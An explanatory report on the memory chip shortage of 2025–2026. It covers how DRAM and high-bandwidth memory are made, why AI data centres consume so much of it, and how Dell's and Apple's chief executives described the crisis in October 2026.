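# The October 2026 warnings of a deepening AI-driven memory chip shortage

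## How memory chips are made and why AI has made them scarce

In mid-October 2026 the heads of Dell and Apple, two of the world's largest buyers of computer memory, warned about how scarce it had become. Michael Dell, Dell's founder and chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that supply would get tighter in 2027 and that he expected no large new capacity until 2029 or 2030, according to IT之家's *戴尔CEO预警：2027年内存短缺情况将进一步恶化* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. John Ternus, Apple's chief executive since 1 September, called the shortage a crisis in an interview with *Time*, according to Kitson's *Apple CEO John Ternus calls shortage of memory chips a “serious crisis”* (2026). Both companies compete for chips with the builders of AI data centres, whose orders have outgrown what the world's memory factories can make.

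Most of the chips in short supply are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory that holds the programs and data a computer, phone or server is using at the moment. Each bit, a one or a zero, is stored as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the data is lost when the power goes off. NAND flash, the other main kind of memory, is much slower but holds its charge for years without power, so it is used for storage in phones and solid-state drives. NAND has run short too, in part because makers have switched some factory space to DRAM, as the American maker Micron told investors in June 2026.

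Both kinds begin as a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits on the wafer layer by layer over about three months. The maker then cuts it into hundreds of chips, called dies, and throws away the ones that fail their tests. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month, but customers pay for bits. The number of bits on a wafer depends on how small the memory cells are, how much of each die they cover and how many of the dies work.

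For decades, chipmakers increased their output of memory bits mainly by shrinking the cells. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DRAM density once doubled every 18 months, or about a hundredfold in ten years, but then slowed to a single doubling in a decade. A maker that wants to sell many more bits now has to process many more wafers, which requires more factory space.

### High-bandwidth memory and the wafers it uses

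High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ordinary server memory are both DRAM, but their chips are arranged differently. In ordinary server memory, currently DDR5, the chips sit in a row on a small board that plugs into a socket some way from the processor. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks eight, twelve or more DRAM dies on a base die and joins them by metal-filled holes running down through the silicon. The stack then goes into the same package as the accelerator, the processor that does the AI work, and very short, dense connections link the two. HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, has about a thousand of these connections per stack, and its successor, HBM4, has about two thousand, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of a Micron engineer's talk.

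HBM transfers data much faster than conventional memory. A single HBM3E stack delivers 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes for a DDR5 module, according to Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair. Mujtaba reported in early 2026, when volume shipments began, that Micron's twelve-layer HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes and delivers more than 2.8 terabytes a second.

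HBM needs more silicon than ordinary DRAM because its many connections take up room on the die that could have held memory cells, and a fault in one layer can spoil a whole stack. In 2024 HBM took up 60% more wafer area than ordinary DRAM and only 50–60% of it worked, according to *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm whose surveys of the memory market are widely used. At a 55% yield, a bit of HBM therefore needed about 2.9 times the wafer area of an ordinary bit (1.6 ÷ 0.55), assuming nearly all the ordinary dies worked. Yields have improved since, but TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity* (2025) reports that HBM4's extra connections make each die larger.

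Makers call this the trade ratio. In its December 2025 *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron put it at three to one against DDR5 and said it would rise with every generation. In August 2026, Sumit Sadana, a Micron executive vice president, said the company gives up about 300 bits of DDR5 to make 100 bits of HBM3E, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). He said the ratio will approach four to one by HBM4E, which is due in 2027. HBM4's ratio falls between the two.

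A hypothetical fab runs 100 wafers of DDR5, each yielding one unit of bits. Its owner then moves ten of those wafers to HBM.

| | All 100 wafers on DDR5 | 10 moved to HBM at 3:1 | 10 moved to HBM at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 bits | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| HBM bits | 0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| All bits | 100 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

The fab makes ten fewer units of DDR5 and about three more of HBM. It is as busy as before but produces about 7% less memory.

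Micron sells memory and benefits from figures that make it look valuable, but its ratio of three to one is a fair working number because it lies between two outside estimates. TrendForce's area and yield figures for 2024 gave a ratio of about 2.9, as worked out above. TrendForce (2025) later estimated that a gigabyte of HBM takes up four times the manufacturing capacity of a gigabyte of standard DRAM.

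HBM has taken wafers from conventional DRAM (all DRAM other than HBM), but buyers also want more conventional DRAM than before, and a good part of that demand comes from AI data centres. Taiwan's *Commercial Times* estimated, in a figure TrendForce relayed in the same article, that AI would take up the equivalent of nearly 20% of the world's DRAM output in 2026, while capacity grew by only 10–15% a year. Micron was more hopeful about supply and expected the industry to ship around 20% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. HBM will squeeze conventional DRAM supply harder in 2027, when HBM4E is due with its ratio of nearly four to one.

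### What AI systems keep in memory

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training. Running the model requires loading them into memory. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, currently the leading accelerator on the market, has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory, according to specifications published by Wccftech, so holding that model's weights takes four of these GPUs.

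Memory speed matters as much as capacity. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the weights the model uses for that token. Rubin reads its memory at 22 terabytes a second, so it can read all 288 gigabytes in 13 milliseconds. At the speed of one DDR5 module, the same read would take about three seconds at best. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users from one pass through the weights, but they still need fast memory. A Micron engineer said in August that the computing power of accelerators roughly triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026). Designers have responded by putting more HBM around the processor. In a package with two GPU dies and eight twelve-layer stacks of HBM4, memory makes up about 90% of the silicon.

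Then there are the conversations. Each new token depends on the ones before it, and working through the whole text again every time would be very slow. So for each earlier token the system stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, at every layer of the network. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and its size is easy to work out:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × numbers in each list × bytes per number

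Suppose a model has 80 layers, with two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer and two bytes per number. Each token then takes up 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, takes up 33 gigabytes. Nine such conversations would exceed the memory of a Rubin GPU even if it held no weights. Users share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache unless two of them have the same opening text. The cache also grows as people submit longer documents and as AI agents work for hours on one task. Engineers can compress the cache, and they move idle conversations to cheaper memory or flash drives, which frees HBM but adds to demand for those other chips.

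AI racks also use large amounts of cheaper memory. Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), with 20.7 terabytes of HBM4 and 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, according to Nvidia's datasheet. LPDDR5X is the low-power conventional DRAM used in phones and laptops. At three times as many wafers per terabyte, the rack's HBM takes as many wafers as 62 terabytes of conventional memory, so the two kinds use about the same amount of fab capacity.

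Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs include 12 petabytes of HBM4 and up to 30 petabytes of LPDDR5X (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Many flagship phones now have 12 gigabytes of memory, so the LPDDR5X could equip up to two and a half million of them. The wafers used to make the HBM could have supplied memory for roughly three million more.

Ordinary servers have also added to the demand for memory. As companies moved from training models to running them for customers, the big cloud operators extended their building plans from AI servers to general-purpose ones, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). They then sought plain DDR5 modules of nearly every size.

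### Three makers and the slump of 2023

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. CXMT, the largest Chinese maker, is a smaller competitor. They build conventional memory to common industry standards, so one maker's DDR5 can generally replace another's, and they compete largely on price.

A large buyer such as Dell negotiates a contract price with the makers, usually for a quarter at a time. Buyers who need chips immediately or are too small to negotiate buy on the open market at the spot price, which changes daily and often changes direction before contract prices do. HBM has been sold under yearly agreements because a maker has to qualify its stacks for a particular accelerator and plan wafer production well ahead. Micron had fixed the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply by mid-December 2025.

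Memory has always been a business of booms and busts. A fab takes years to build, and most of its cost is fixed once it stands. When prices are high, chipmakers tend to order new capacity at the same time, and it all arrives together, often after demand has cooled. Prices then collapse, because a company that has already paid for a fab loses less by selling chips cheaply than by leaving the fab idle. The peaks can be years apart. In the autumn of 2025, Micron set a quarterly record for free cash flow, the cash left over after investment. The previous record dated from 2018, Micron told investors.

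The bust behind the present shortage came in 2022 and 2023. Households and offices had bought computers heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Unsold chips piled up, and DRAM prices fell by more than half. All three large makers lost money on memory in 2023. SK Hynix cut its investment for the year by more than half, and Micron cut its own by roughly 40%. Samsung, which had usually maintained production through slumps while its rivals cut back, also announced lower output in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. A fab takes around four years to build, so any that makers put off starting in 2023 cannot open in 2027.

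Investment recovered in 2024 as prices rose, and makers gave HBM priority for the new capacity because it was their most profitable product. They still had reason to be careful because of concerns about a glut in 2025. TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns* reported a TrendForce forecast that HBM would make up 10% of all DRAM bits that year. But by the autumn of 2025, buyers faced a shortage.

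It is debatable how much of the shortage the makers have chosen. The market researcher IDC (2026) names AI as the main cause but also cites "deliberate supply discipline" by the large producers, who put advanced products and profit ahead of volume. Micron blames too little clean-room space (the dust-free halls where chips are made), long building times and too few skilled workers. Both explanations can be true, and Micron's remarks in December 2025 contain elements of each. The company expected supply to stay "substantially short" of demand for the foreseeable future, yet it raised its planned spending for the fiscal year only from $18 billion to about $20 billion and promised shareholders it would remain disciplined. That caution is unsurprising after the 2023 downturn, but it means that part of the gap reflects a business decision, which the makers could revise if they came to trust that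 demand would last.

### From autumn 2025 to summer 2026

The memory market shifted toward shortage in the third quarter of 2025. According to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-price service, cloud companies were installing AI servers faster than expected and began to stock up on DDR5 and plan their purchases for 2026 and 2027, and a general shortage followed. On 23 September, Micron reported firm DRAM prices across its markets in its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). At the end of October, cloud operators were still increasing their orders and suppliers were still raising their quotes, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025).

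By November the shortage had spread to older types of chip, which makers had neglected in favour of memory for AI. Reuters' *Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026* (2025) reported that this shortage had begun about two months earlier, and included a new warning from Counterpoint, a market research firm. Nvidia had begun to use phone-type memory in its AI servers, which brought a very large customer into a market where the buyers had mostly been phone makers.

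In December Micron left the consumer memory business to focus on data centres. The online guide The Machine Behind AI attributes the move to the shift of wafers into HBM. On 17 December Micron told investors that it could not meet demand in any of its market segments.

HBM had been the more profitable use of a wafer for years, but its prices stayed fixed for the year while DDR5 prices rose every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM, according to DRAMeXchange. Some makers had already begun to move capacity back to DDR5, which complicates the common account that HBM simply takes over memory production. From then on, accelerator companies had to outbid buyers of ordinary server memory for the same wafers, and they were in a weak position when talks on HBM4 for 2027 opened that spring. TrendForce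 expected the makers to push through large price increases (*HBM Market Outlook*, 2026).

Buyers also began to commit for much longer. In March Micron announced its first five-year supply agreement. By late June it had 16, most of the larger ones running to the end of 2030 and together covering about a fifth of its DRAM volume over the period. Customers must pay for the agreed amount whether or not they take it, and the largest contracts set both a minimum and a maximum price. Customers usually accept such terms only when they fear going without memory more than overpaying for it. On a call in late June, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that supply should improve gradually in 2028 but that he could not see when it would catch up with demand. In July SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, called 2027 the "worst year" and said he expected the shortage to last until 2030 (Roach,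 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). He was speaking on the day SK Hynix's shares began trading on Nasdaq, when a long shortage was good news for investors.

What happened to Nvidia is harder to put down to salesmanship. As the largest seller of accelerators, it might expect suppliers to serve it first. But in June it decided to halve the LPDDR5X on each Vera Rubin module because suppliers had not allotted it enough in their early plans for 2027, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026). Nvidia meant to ship more modules with less memory in each, so its total demand did not fall. It had also designed Rubin Ultra, its next accelerator, around twelve-layer stacks of HBM4E. Over the summer it started to consider eight-layer stacks and plain HBM4 instead, partly because it was unclear when the makers' HBM4E would pass its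 tests and partly because DRAM supply would stay tight through 2027, as TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported on 4 August. An eight-layer stack needs a third fewer DRAM dies than a twelve-layer one.

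## Michael Dell's warning that supply will be tighter in 2027

Dell Technologies makes PCs, servers and storage systems, so it needs nearly every kind of memory that has run short. On 19 October 2026, TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028* reported the warning Michael Dell gave in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. IT之家 gives a fuller account, though it paraphrases Dell rather than quoting him. Dell expected supply to be tighter in 2027 because AI data centres would keep absorbing DRAM and HBM. His company had about $95 billion of undelivered AI server orders, which the memory shortage was delaying. He expected new capacity in 2029 or 2030 because a fab takes four years to build.

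Other outlets turned this into differing forecasts of how long the shortage would last. TechRadar's headline had Dell warning that the crisis "could last until 2030". The Polish site PurePC wrote in *Kryzys na rynku pamięci może się jeszcze pogłębić* (2026) that the problems might last four more years. A Hungarian report, HardverFokusz.hu's *Dell* (2026), had a headline about a severe shortage until 2027. In IT之家's account, Dell gave a date for new factories but not for the end of the shortage. The forecast of a shortage until 2030 came from SK Hynix's chief executive, whom IT之家 cites alongside Dell. The shortage could ease before 2029 if AI companies cut their spending, or continue after 2030 if demand outgrew the new fabs.

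The accounts also differ on what will happen in 2029 or 2030. IT之家 reports that significant new capacity will appear then, while HardverFokusz.hu reports that new fabs will reach full capacity. Fabs produce chips for sale well before they reach full capacity, so HardverFokusz.hu's version would allow some relief earlier.

### How Dell's view changed during 2026

Dell's executives had been talking about memory for months. In March, John Roese, the company's chief technology officer, briefed reporters at a Dell event for government customers. According to Nextgov's *AI has created ‘almost infinite demand’ for memory components, Dell execs say* (2026), the executives saw memory as the main supply problem facing the United States and wanted policymakers to avoid making it worse with regulation.

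On a call with Bank of America in early April, Michael Dell gave the same building time for a fab and said the 2023 slump had left memory makers with "PTSD" and slow to invest. He said they were "like scared little puppies", according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Memory crisis ‘like the Superbowl for us’, Michael Dell says* (2026). He added that prices might come down, "but probably not".

He was more hopeful about 2027 in May than he later became. At the company's annual conference that month, he said that supply and demand might have come closer to balance in the second half of 2027 if not for AI agents, but that it now felt as if that point was "getting pushed out a bit". CRN, a trade magazine, interpreted this as 2028 in its report from the event, *Dell CEO Michael Dell*. Several resellers CRN interviewed there already thought the shortage could run into 2030, a date that appeared in headlines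 about Dell five months later.

By 9 September he had gone from speaking of a delay of "a bit" to telling a Goldman Sachs investor conference that there was a "structural shortage probably worse in 2027 than in 2026", according to a second CRN article headed *Dell CEO Michael Dell*. He attributed the shortage to AI moving from plain language models to reasoning models and then to agents in less time than it takes to build a fab.

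So his view of demand in 2027 worsened between May and September, while his view of supply hardly changed. The October date follows from his April statement that a fab started in 2025 or 2026 and built in four years will open in 2029 or 2030.

Jeff Clarke, Dell's vice chairman and chief operating officer, went further in a September meeting with Morgan Stanley. He said that shortages of key parts could last five years or more if AI workloads kept growing, and that he worried most about memory and hard drives, which data centres use for bulk storage. Dell now operates on the assumption that such shortages could last for years, according to 李's *戴尔高管：“代理AI”这次不一样，关键组件（主要是内存和HDD）短缺可能持续5年以上*.

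Clarke's case depends on demand. Morgan Stanley counted eight booms and busts in computer hardware over forty years, driven largely by when customers replaced old machines. During the pandemic, people bought extra PCs, and afterwards the market shrank back to about its old size. Clarke argues that agents are different because companies can use them to get more work done without hiring, and so will keep adding computing power. Dell expects data centres to add 200 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and Clarke expects AI systems to generate 87 times as many tokens.

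Those projections come from a company that sells servers. Memory demand does not have to rise as fast as the number of tokens, since many users can share a model's weights. Clarke's claim that this shortage is unusual is better supported. According to Morgan Stanley, past shortages of such parts usually lasted two to four quarters, and the present one began in the third quarter of 2025.

### The 625-fold estimate

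On the April call, Dell also estimated that AI's demand for memory would grow about 625-fold, according to LongPort's *Dell CEO*. Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2022, had 80 gigabytes of memory. Dell expected an accelerator to have about 2 terabytes by 2028, or 25 times as much, and he multiplied that by an expected 25-fold increase in the number of accelerators in data centres.

The result covers only the memory attached to accelerators, which is mostly HBM and was a small part of the DRAM market in 2022. It leaves out PCs, phones and ordinary servers, where demand has grown far more slowly. It also leaves out the other memory in an AI rack. According to PC Gamer's *Dell's CEO reckons that the total memory demand from the entire AI*, a full rack of Nvidia's earlier GB200 system could hold 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X and 547 terabytes of flash.

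PC Gamer also questioned the 2-terabyte figure. It suggested that Dell had used the most memory a Vera Rubin module could support, and that most modules would have 576 gigabytes of HBM4, which lowers the answer to 180. But a Vera Rubin module has two GPUs with 288 gigabytes each, so counting by the GPU, as Dell did for the H100, gives 90.

| Memory per accelerator in 2028 | Compared with 80 GB | Total memory with 25 times as many accelerators |
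|---|---|---|
| 288 GB, as in a Rubin GPU today | 3.6 times | 90 times |
| 576 GB, PC Gamer's figure | 7.2 times | 180 times |
| 1 TB | 12.5 times | about 310 times |
| 2 TB, Dell's figure | 25 times | 625 times |

The first two rows use 2026 hardware, but Dell was talking about 2028. He told Bank of America that future accelerators could have 1 terabyte of memory, and later 2, according to MarketBeat's *Dell Technologies CEO Michael Dell Sees AI Servers Scaling to $50B*.

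Even so, 2 terabytes is the weaker of his two assumptions. It would require seven times the memory of a Rubin GPU within about two years, while the shortage is pushing designers to use less. Nvidia has considered shorter HBM stacks for Rubin's successor. The growth in the number of accelerators is easier to believe. His company's annual sales of AI servers grew from $2 billion to $25 billion in two years, and it expects $78 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2027. Dollar sales exaggerate the growth in units because newer accelerators cost more, but 25 times as many over six years is plausible.

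Multiplying the two assumed growth rates can also count some of the growth twice, because the rates are not independent. A chip designer can put more GPU dies into one package and call the whole package an accelerator. Memory per accelerator then goes up, but customers need fewer accelerators for the same work.

Growth of 625 times in six years means nearly tripling every year. If the world's output of DRAM bits rose by 20% a year, the rate Micron expected for 2026, output in 2028 would be three times that of 2022. For accelerators' yearly use of memory to grow 625-fold within that limit, they would have to start from less than half a per cent of the world's DRAM in 2022 and take all of it in 2028. Dell's figure is best read as what AI companies might want if memory were plentiful, since it cannot be a forecast of what they will get.

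### Memory and the backlog of AI servers

Dell has to deliver an AI server as a complete system, so it needs both HBM, which the accelerator's supplier must secure, and conventional DRAM for the rest of the server. A shortage of either can delay delivery, as HardverFokusz.hu notes. Clarke said earlier in the year that demand exceeded supply "with memory as the primary constraint", according to CIO Dive.

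The $95 billion in the October interview was Dell's backlog at the end of its second fiscal quarter, which the company reported on 1 September, according to The Daily Upside's *Dell Buoys AI Trade Amid Looming Chip Shortages*. Dell had sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in that quarter, so the backlog was worth nearly six quarters of sales. Dell Technologies (2026) reported on 24 November that the backlog had grown to $132.3 billion by the end of the third quarter, after $60.2 billion of new AI orders and $22.0 billion of AI server sales. The new backlog was worth six quarters of sales at the third-quarter rate.

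That backlog reflects more than servers waiting for memory. Some customers order long before they can use the machines. In May, Louis DeVito, who runs IT procurement for Johns Hopkins University and its health system, was planning purchases for a 6-megawatt AI data centre in September 2027 and asking Dell when he would have to order, CRN reported. Clarke said in November that Dell checks whether each AI customer has access to capital, land and power. A lack of any of these could also delay an installation. The backlog is also measured in dollars, so it rises when memory makes each server more expensive.

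Despite the shortage, Dell's sales of AI servers rose by about a third from the second quarter to the third. But its new orders for them were worth nearly three times its sales, and Clarke told investors in November that the gap between demand and supply was widening. *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that he expected the imbalance to be greater in 2027 than in 2026. His forecast repeats Michael Dell's warning and is supported by newer order figures, though it comes from the same company.

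### How Dell buys memory and sets its prices

Dell avoids holding much memory in stock. Michael Dell said in April that the company makes no supply commitments "until we have actual orders" and generally buys no material until a customer has placed one, MarketBeat reported. In October he said that it buys DRAM close to final assembly and also signs long-term supply agreements, according to IT之家. The company could do both if an agreement reserves a volume of chips and Dell takes delivery as orders come in, but he did not explain the terms or say how far the arrangements cover consumer products.

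Buying late costs more when prices are rising, but it protects Dell from being left with expensive chips if prices fall. The method works because Dell can change its own prices quickly. Clarke said in May that the company was in effect repricing its systems "every day", according to Interactive Brokers. Patrick Shelley, chief technology officer of the reseller PKA Technologies, told CRN that a buyer who shops around for two or three weeks finds that the quote has expired and the price has gone up.

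Large customers can get some protection by committing early. Clarke said that Dell was discussing three-, four- and five-year arrangements with them, and that they increasingly cared more about getting equipment than the lowest price. Michael Dell told the Goldman Sachs conference that customers go through "five stages of grief" over a price rise and then ask whether Dell can supply them for the next year or two.

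When parts are short, Dell gives them first to its most profitable products, Clarke told Morgan Stanley. In practice that favours servers. In the third quarter Dell's infrastructure business, which sells servers, storage and networking, made an operating profit of $7.1 billion on revenue of $42.0 billion, or about 17%. Its PC business made $704 million on $12.9 billion, or about 5%, according to CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026).

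PC buyers have paid more as a result. Dell raised its PC prices by 15–20% at the end of 2025 and was reportedly about to raise monitor prices in October 2026, according to IT之家. Yet its third-quarter PC revenue was only 3% higher than a year earlier. If the average price rose by 15–20%, Dell sold about 10–14% fewer machines. Consumer revenue fell by 15%, while sales to businesses rose by 6%, according to 凤凰网科技's *戴尔Q3营收549亿美元同比增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元* (2026).

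### What Dell gains from a shortage

Michael Dell has openly said that shortages help his company. "We kind of love it when there's a supply chain challenge," he told Bank of America in April, calling it "the Super Bowl for us". He argued that Dell's size and long relationships with chipmakers get it parts that rivals cannot. In September he agreed that the tighter supply became, the better Dell would probably do against its competitors. He said memory makers want a customer that will still be buying in 2032 and 2038.

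The way Dell sets prices also lets it benefit from more expensive memory. Michael Dell said in April that the company was raising prices "to protect gross margins". Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after paying for the product itself. If a company keeps that share fixed, it makes more dollars of profit on each sale when parts cost more, and it gains as long as customers keep buying. For example, a server with $1,000 of parts and a gross margin of 21% sells for about $1,266 and leaves $266. If memory adds $500 to the cost of the parts, the same margin gives a price of about $1,899 and leaves $399.

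Dell's November results fit this pattern. Adding its operating expenses back to its operating profit gives the gross margin.

| Share of Dell's revenue | August–October 2025 | August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 21% | 21% |
| Operating expenses | 13% | 7% |
| Operating profit | 8% | 14% |

Revenue doubled from $27.0 billion to $54.9 billion and the gross margin hardly changed, so Dell passed on its higher costs with its usual percentage on top. Operating profit more than tripled because staff and other running costs grew far more slowly than sales. Although the overall margin was steady, Clarke acknowledged to Morgan Stanley that margins on comparable servers and storage had been rising. The bank had attributed part of this to sellers adding extra profit on top of more expensive memory. Clarke said the reasons were the priority Dell gives its most profitable products and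 a growing market in which sellers have less need to cut prices to win customers.

All this gives Dell a reason to talk about scarcity, and a warning that 2027 will be worse also gives customers a reason to order now. His resellers use it that way. Shelley tells customers that today's price is the best they will get. C.R. Howdyshell, chief executive of the reseller Advizex, told CRN that planning for shortages was "creating some pull-forward spend", meaning that customers were buying earlier. That makes demand look stronger in 2026 and weaker in a later year. Dell acknowledged some of this in April. In September he said the company watches for customers who order twice or leave equipment unused, and sees no sign of either.

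Three customers support the claim that Dell copes better than its rivals, but two of them resell its products. Shelley said that Dell's delivery times were better, and Bob Venero of Future Tech Enterprise, another reseller, said that Dell's buying power gave it priority with memory makers. DeVito of Johns Hopkins has less reason to flatter Dell, since he also buys from other vendors. He too called its buying power an advantage, and he praised how it had planned with him. None of the three gave figures, and they were discussing Dell's position in the shortage, not how long it would last.

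By 21 October, Barclays analyst Tim Long had lowered his rating on Dell's shares from overweight to equal weight and cut his price target from $603 to $574. He was worried about the high share price, the cost of memory and the outlook for companies' IT budgets. According to 金融界's *戴尔CEO迈克尔·戴尔称，内存短缺远未结束，约950亿美元AI服务器订单交付受限* (2026), an article the site labels as AI-generated, Barclays argued that a good part of the growth in Dell's forecast for the fiscal year came from higher memory costs pushing up selling prices, and that growth could slow sharply over the next two years once memory prices returned to normal.

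The November figures for traditional servers lend Barclays some support. Revenue from these servers and networking reached $15.0 billion, 3.35 times as much as a year earlier. Clarke had told Morgan Stanley in September that shipments of traditional servers were still falling, because one new machine can replace as many as 13 old ones. Part of the increase came from a shift to servers that run AI models on ordinary processors, which Clarke said sell for about twice as much as a standard business server. But even if Dell had switched entirely from standard servers to those, revenue would only have doubled. The rest must have come from selling more machines or charging more for similar ones, and since shipments were falling, higher prices are the more likely explanation.

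The argument is weaker for AI servers. Memory prices alone cannot explain $60.2 billion of new orders in one quarter, when Dell said in April that it had taken $64 billion in the whole previous year. Dell also raised its full-year revenue forecast by $10 billion, $4 billion of it from AI servers and $6 billion from everything else.

Dell's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 suggests the company will benefit less from the shortage. Dell expects revenue to rise slightly, from $54.9 billion to $56.3 billion, but adjusted earnings per share to fall from $9.45 to $8.40. Memory costs may be rising faster than Dell can pass them on, although a larger share of low-margin AI servers could also explain the drop in earnings.

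## Apple's chief executive calls the shortage a crisis

On 15 October 2026, a few days before the press reported Michael Dell's warning, *Time* magazine published its cover interview with John Ternus, *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple* (2026). Ternus had run Apple's hardware engineering before he succeeded Tim Cook, according to MacRumors' *Apple CEO John Ternus Featured on TIME Magazine Cover* (2026). In a summary the same day, *John Ternus Details iPhone Duo Development and Apple's AI Strategy*, Levytam (2026) listed memory last among the interview's subjects, after the screen of the iPhone Duo (Apple's first folding phone) and Siri's use of Google's Gemini technology.

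### What Ternus said

Press reports give different versions of the remark. Kitson put "serious crisis" in quotation marks in the headline but wrote "genuine crisis" without them in the article, and credited another outlet, Business AM. Three Korean reports from 16 October quote Ternus directly. In 박 (2026), *애플 터너스 "메모리 공급난은 위기…모든 선택지 검토*, he calls the constraints on memory supply "clearly a crisis". In the other two, NewsTomato's *애플 CEO “메모리 위기”…중국산 사용 가능성 열어둬* (2026) and 김 (2026), *메모리 공급난은 절대적 위기"···애플, 중국산 반도체 꺼내 들까*, he calls them "an absolute crisis". These two quotations match so closely that they probably come from the same translation. Both Korean phrases are natural translations of "absolutely a crisis", so Ternus probably said something close to that in English. The word "serious" seems to come from journalists, since 김 also uses it, but only in paraphrase.

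In all three Korean reports, Ternus adds that Apple's basic view is that every option has to be on the table. According to 박, Ternus was answering a question about worries in Congress over Apple's tests of Chinese memory. So he was explaining why Apple would consider a Chinese supplier. None of the three reports includes a prediction from him about how long the shortage will last.

Ternus was repeating company policy in stronger language. Eleven weeks earlier, on 30 July, Tim Cook complained on his last results call as chief executive that three companies in effect own the DRAM market, and said that Apple was "evaluating all options" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*).

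Ternus may also have made the remark some weeks before it was published. *Time* sent reporter Andrew Chow to Apple's headquarters in September, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Michael Dell gave investors a similar warning the same month. If Ternus spoke to Chow on that visit, both men gave their warnings a month before the October headlines, and the timing of those headlines reflects publication dates more than any sudden change in the market.

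Apple had an incentive to call the shortage a crisis, because a crisis makes a better case than rising costs for an exception that would let it buy Chinese chips. Senators from both parties objected to such purchases. Ternus told *Time* that he had met Trump administration officials to make sure they were solving the problem together, NewsTomato reported. But sounding desperate weakens a buyer's position with its current suppliers, and a new chief executive has little reason to alarm shareholders. Memory makers gain when customers believe that a shortage will last, so Apple's complaint is somewhat better evidence of a shortage than a similar statement from SK Hynix or Micron.

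### A large buyer with less bargaining power

Apple is among the world's largest buyers of memory, and it can afford to pay. In July it was the world's most valuable company, at $4.9 trillion, and it had made a net profit of $29.8 billion in three months. For years it largely dictated terms to memory makers, according to *Ternus needs to decide on iPhone prices and US production early* (Milan, 2026). Large, regular orders help memory makers keep their expensive fabs busy, especially in a slump.

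AI companies have changed that by offering more. Some paid billions of dollars years in advance to reserve capacity, according to 虎嗅网's *库克退而不休？* (2026), a Chinese article on Ternus's first week in the job. When Apple's long-term agreements ran out, it had to negotiate new prices with Samsung and SK Hynix, which had already promised much of their output to data centres. Makers that can sell everything they produce have less reason to offer volume discounts.

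Apple had softened the rise in memory prices by using stock it bought earlier, 박 reported, but it expected memory to reduce its profits more over time. A company that buys several months' supply before a price rise keeps reporting the old, lower cost until that supply runs out. Apple's reported margin therefore reflects higher memory prices only after a delay, and one good quarter is weak evidence that the company has escaped them.

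It is less clear how far Apple has been unable to get memory chips, rather than just paying more for them. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, reported that the company had cut its 2026 hardware shipment plans because it could not get enough memory, according to 虎嗅网. But in Oreskovic's account of the July call, a shortage of advanced processors held back summer sales. Cook described "very significant constraints" and a quarter of "scrambling on the supply side" on that call, and memory came up mainly as a matter of price. Apple may have lacked both kinds of chip. The evidence that memory has become expensive for Apple is much stronger, since it comes from the company's own executives and price lists.

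### The price rises of June 2026

In an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* on 17 June, Cook warned customers to expect higher prices. By then, data-centre demand had quadrupled what Apple paid for memory and storage chips, according to iClarified's *Tim Cook Warns Apple Price Increases Are 'Unavoidable'* (2026). Cook said Apple had tried to shield its customers but that the situation had become "unsustainable". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Apple to raise prices as memory chip shortage bites, Tim Cook says* that Cook did not say which products would cost more, when, or by how much.

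The answer came before the end of the month. 박 gives the American prices, citing Reuters.

| Product | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| MacBook Air, 512 GB | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% |
| MacBook Pro, 1 TB | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% |
| iPad Air, 128 GB | $599 | $749 | 25% |

Apple also raised the prices of its Apple TV box, its HomePod speaker and its Vision Pro headset, according to 虎嗅网.

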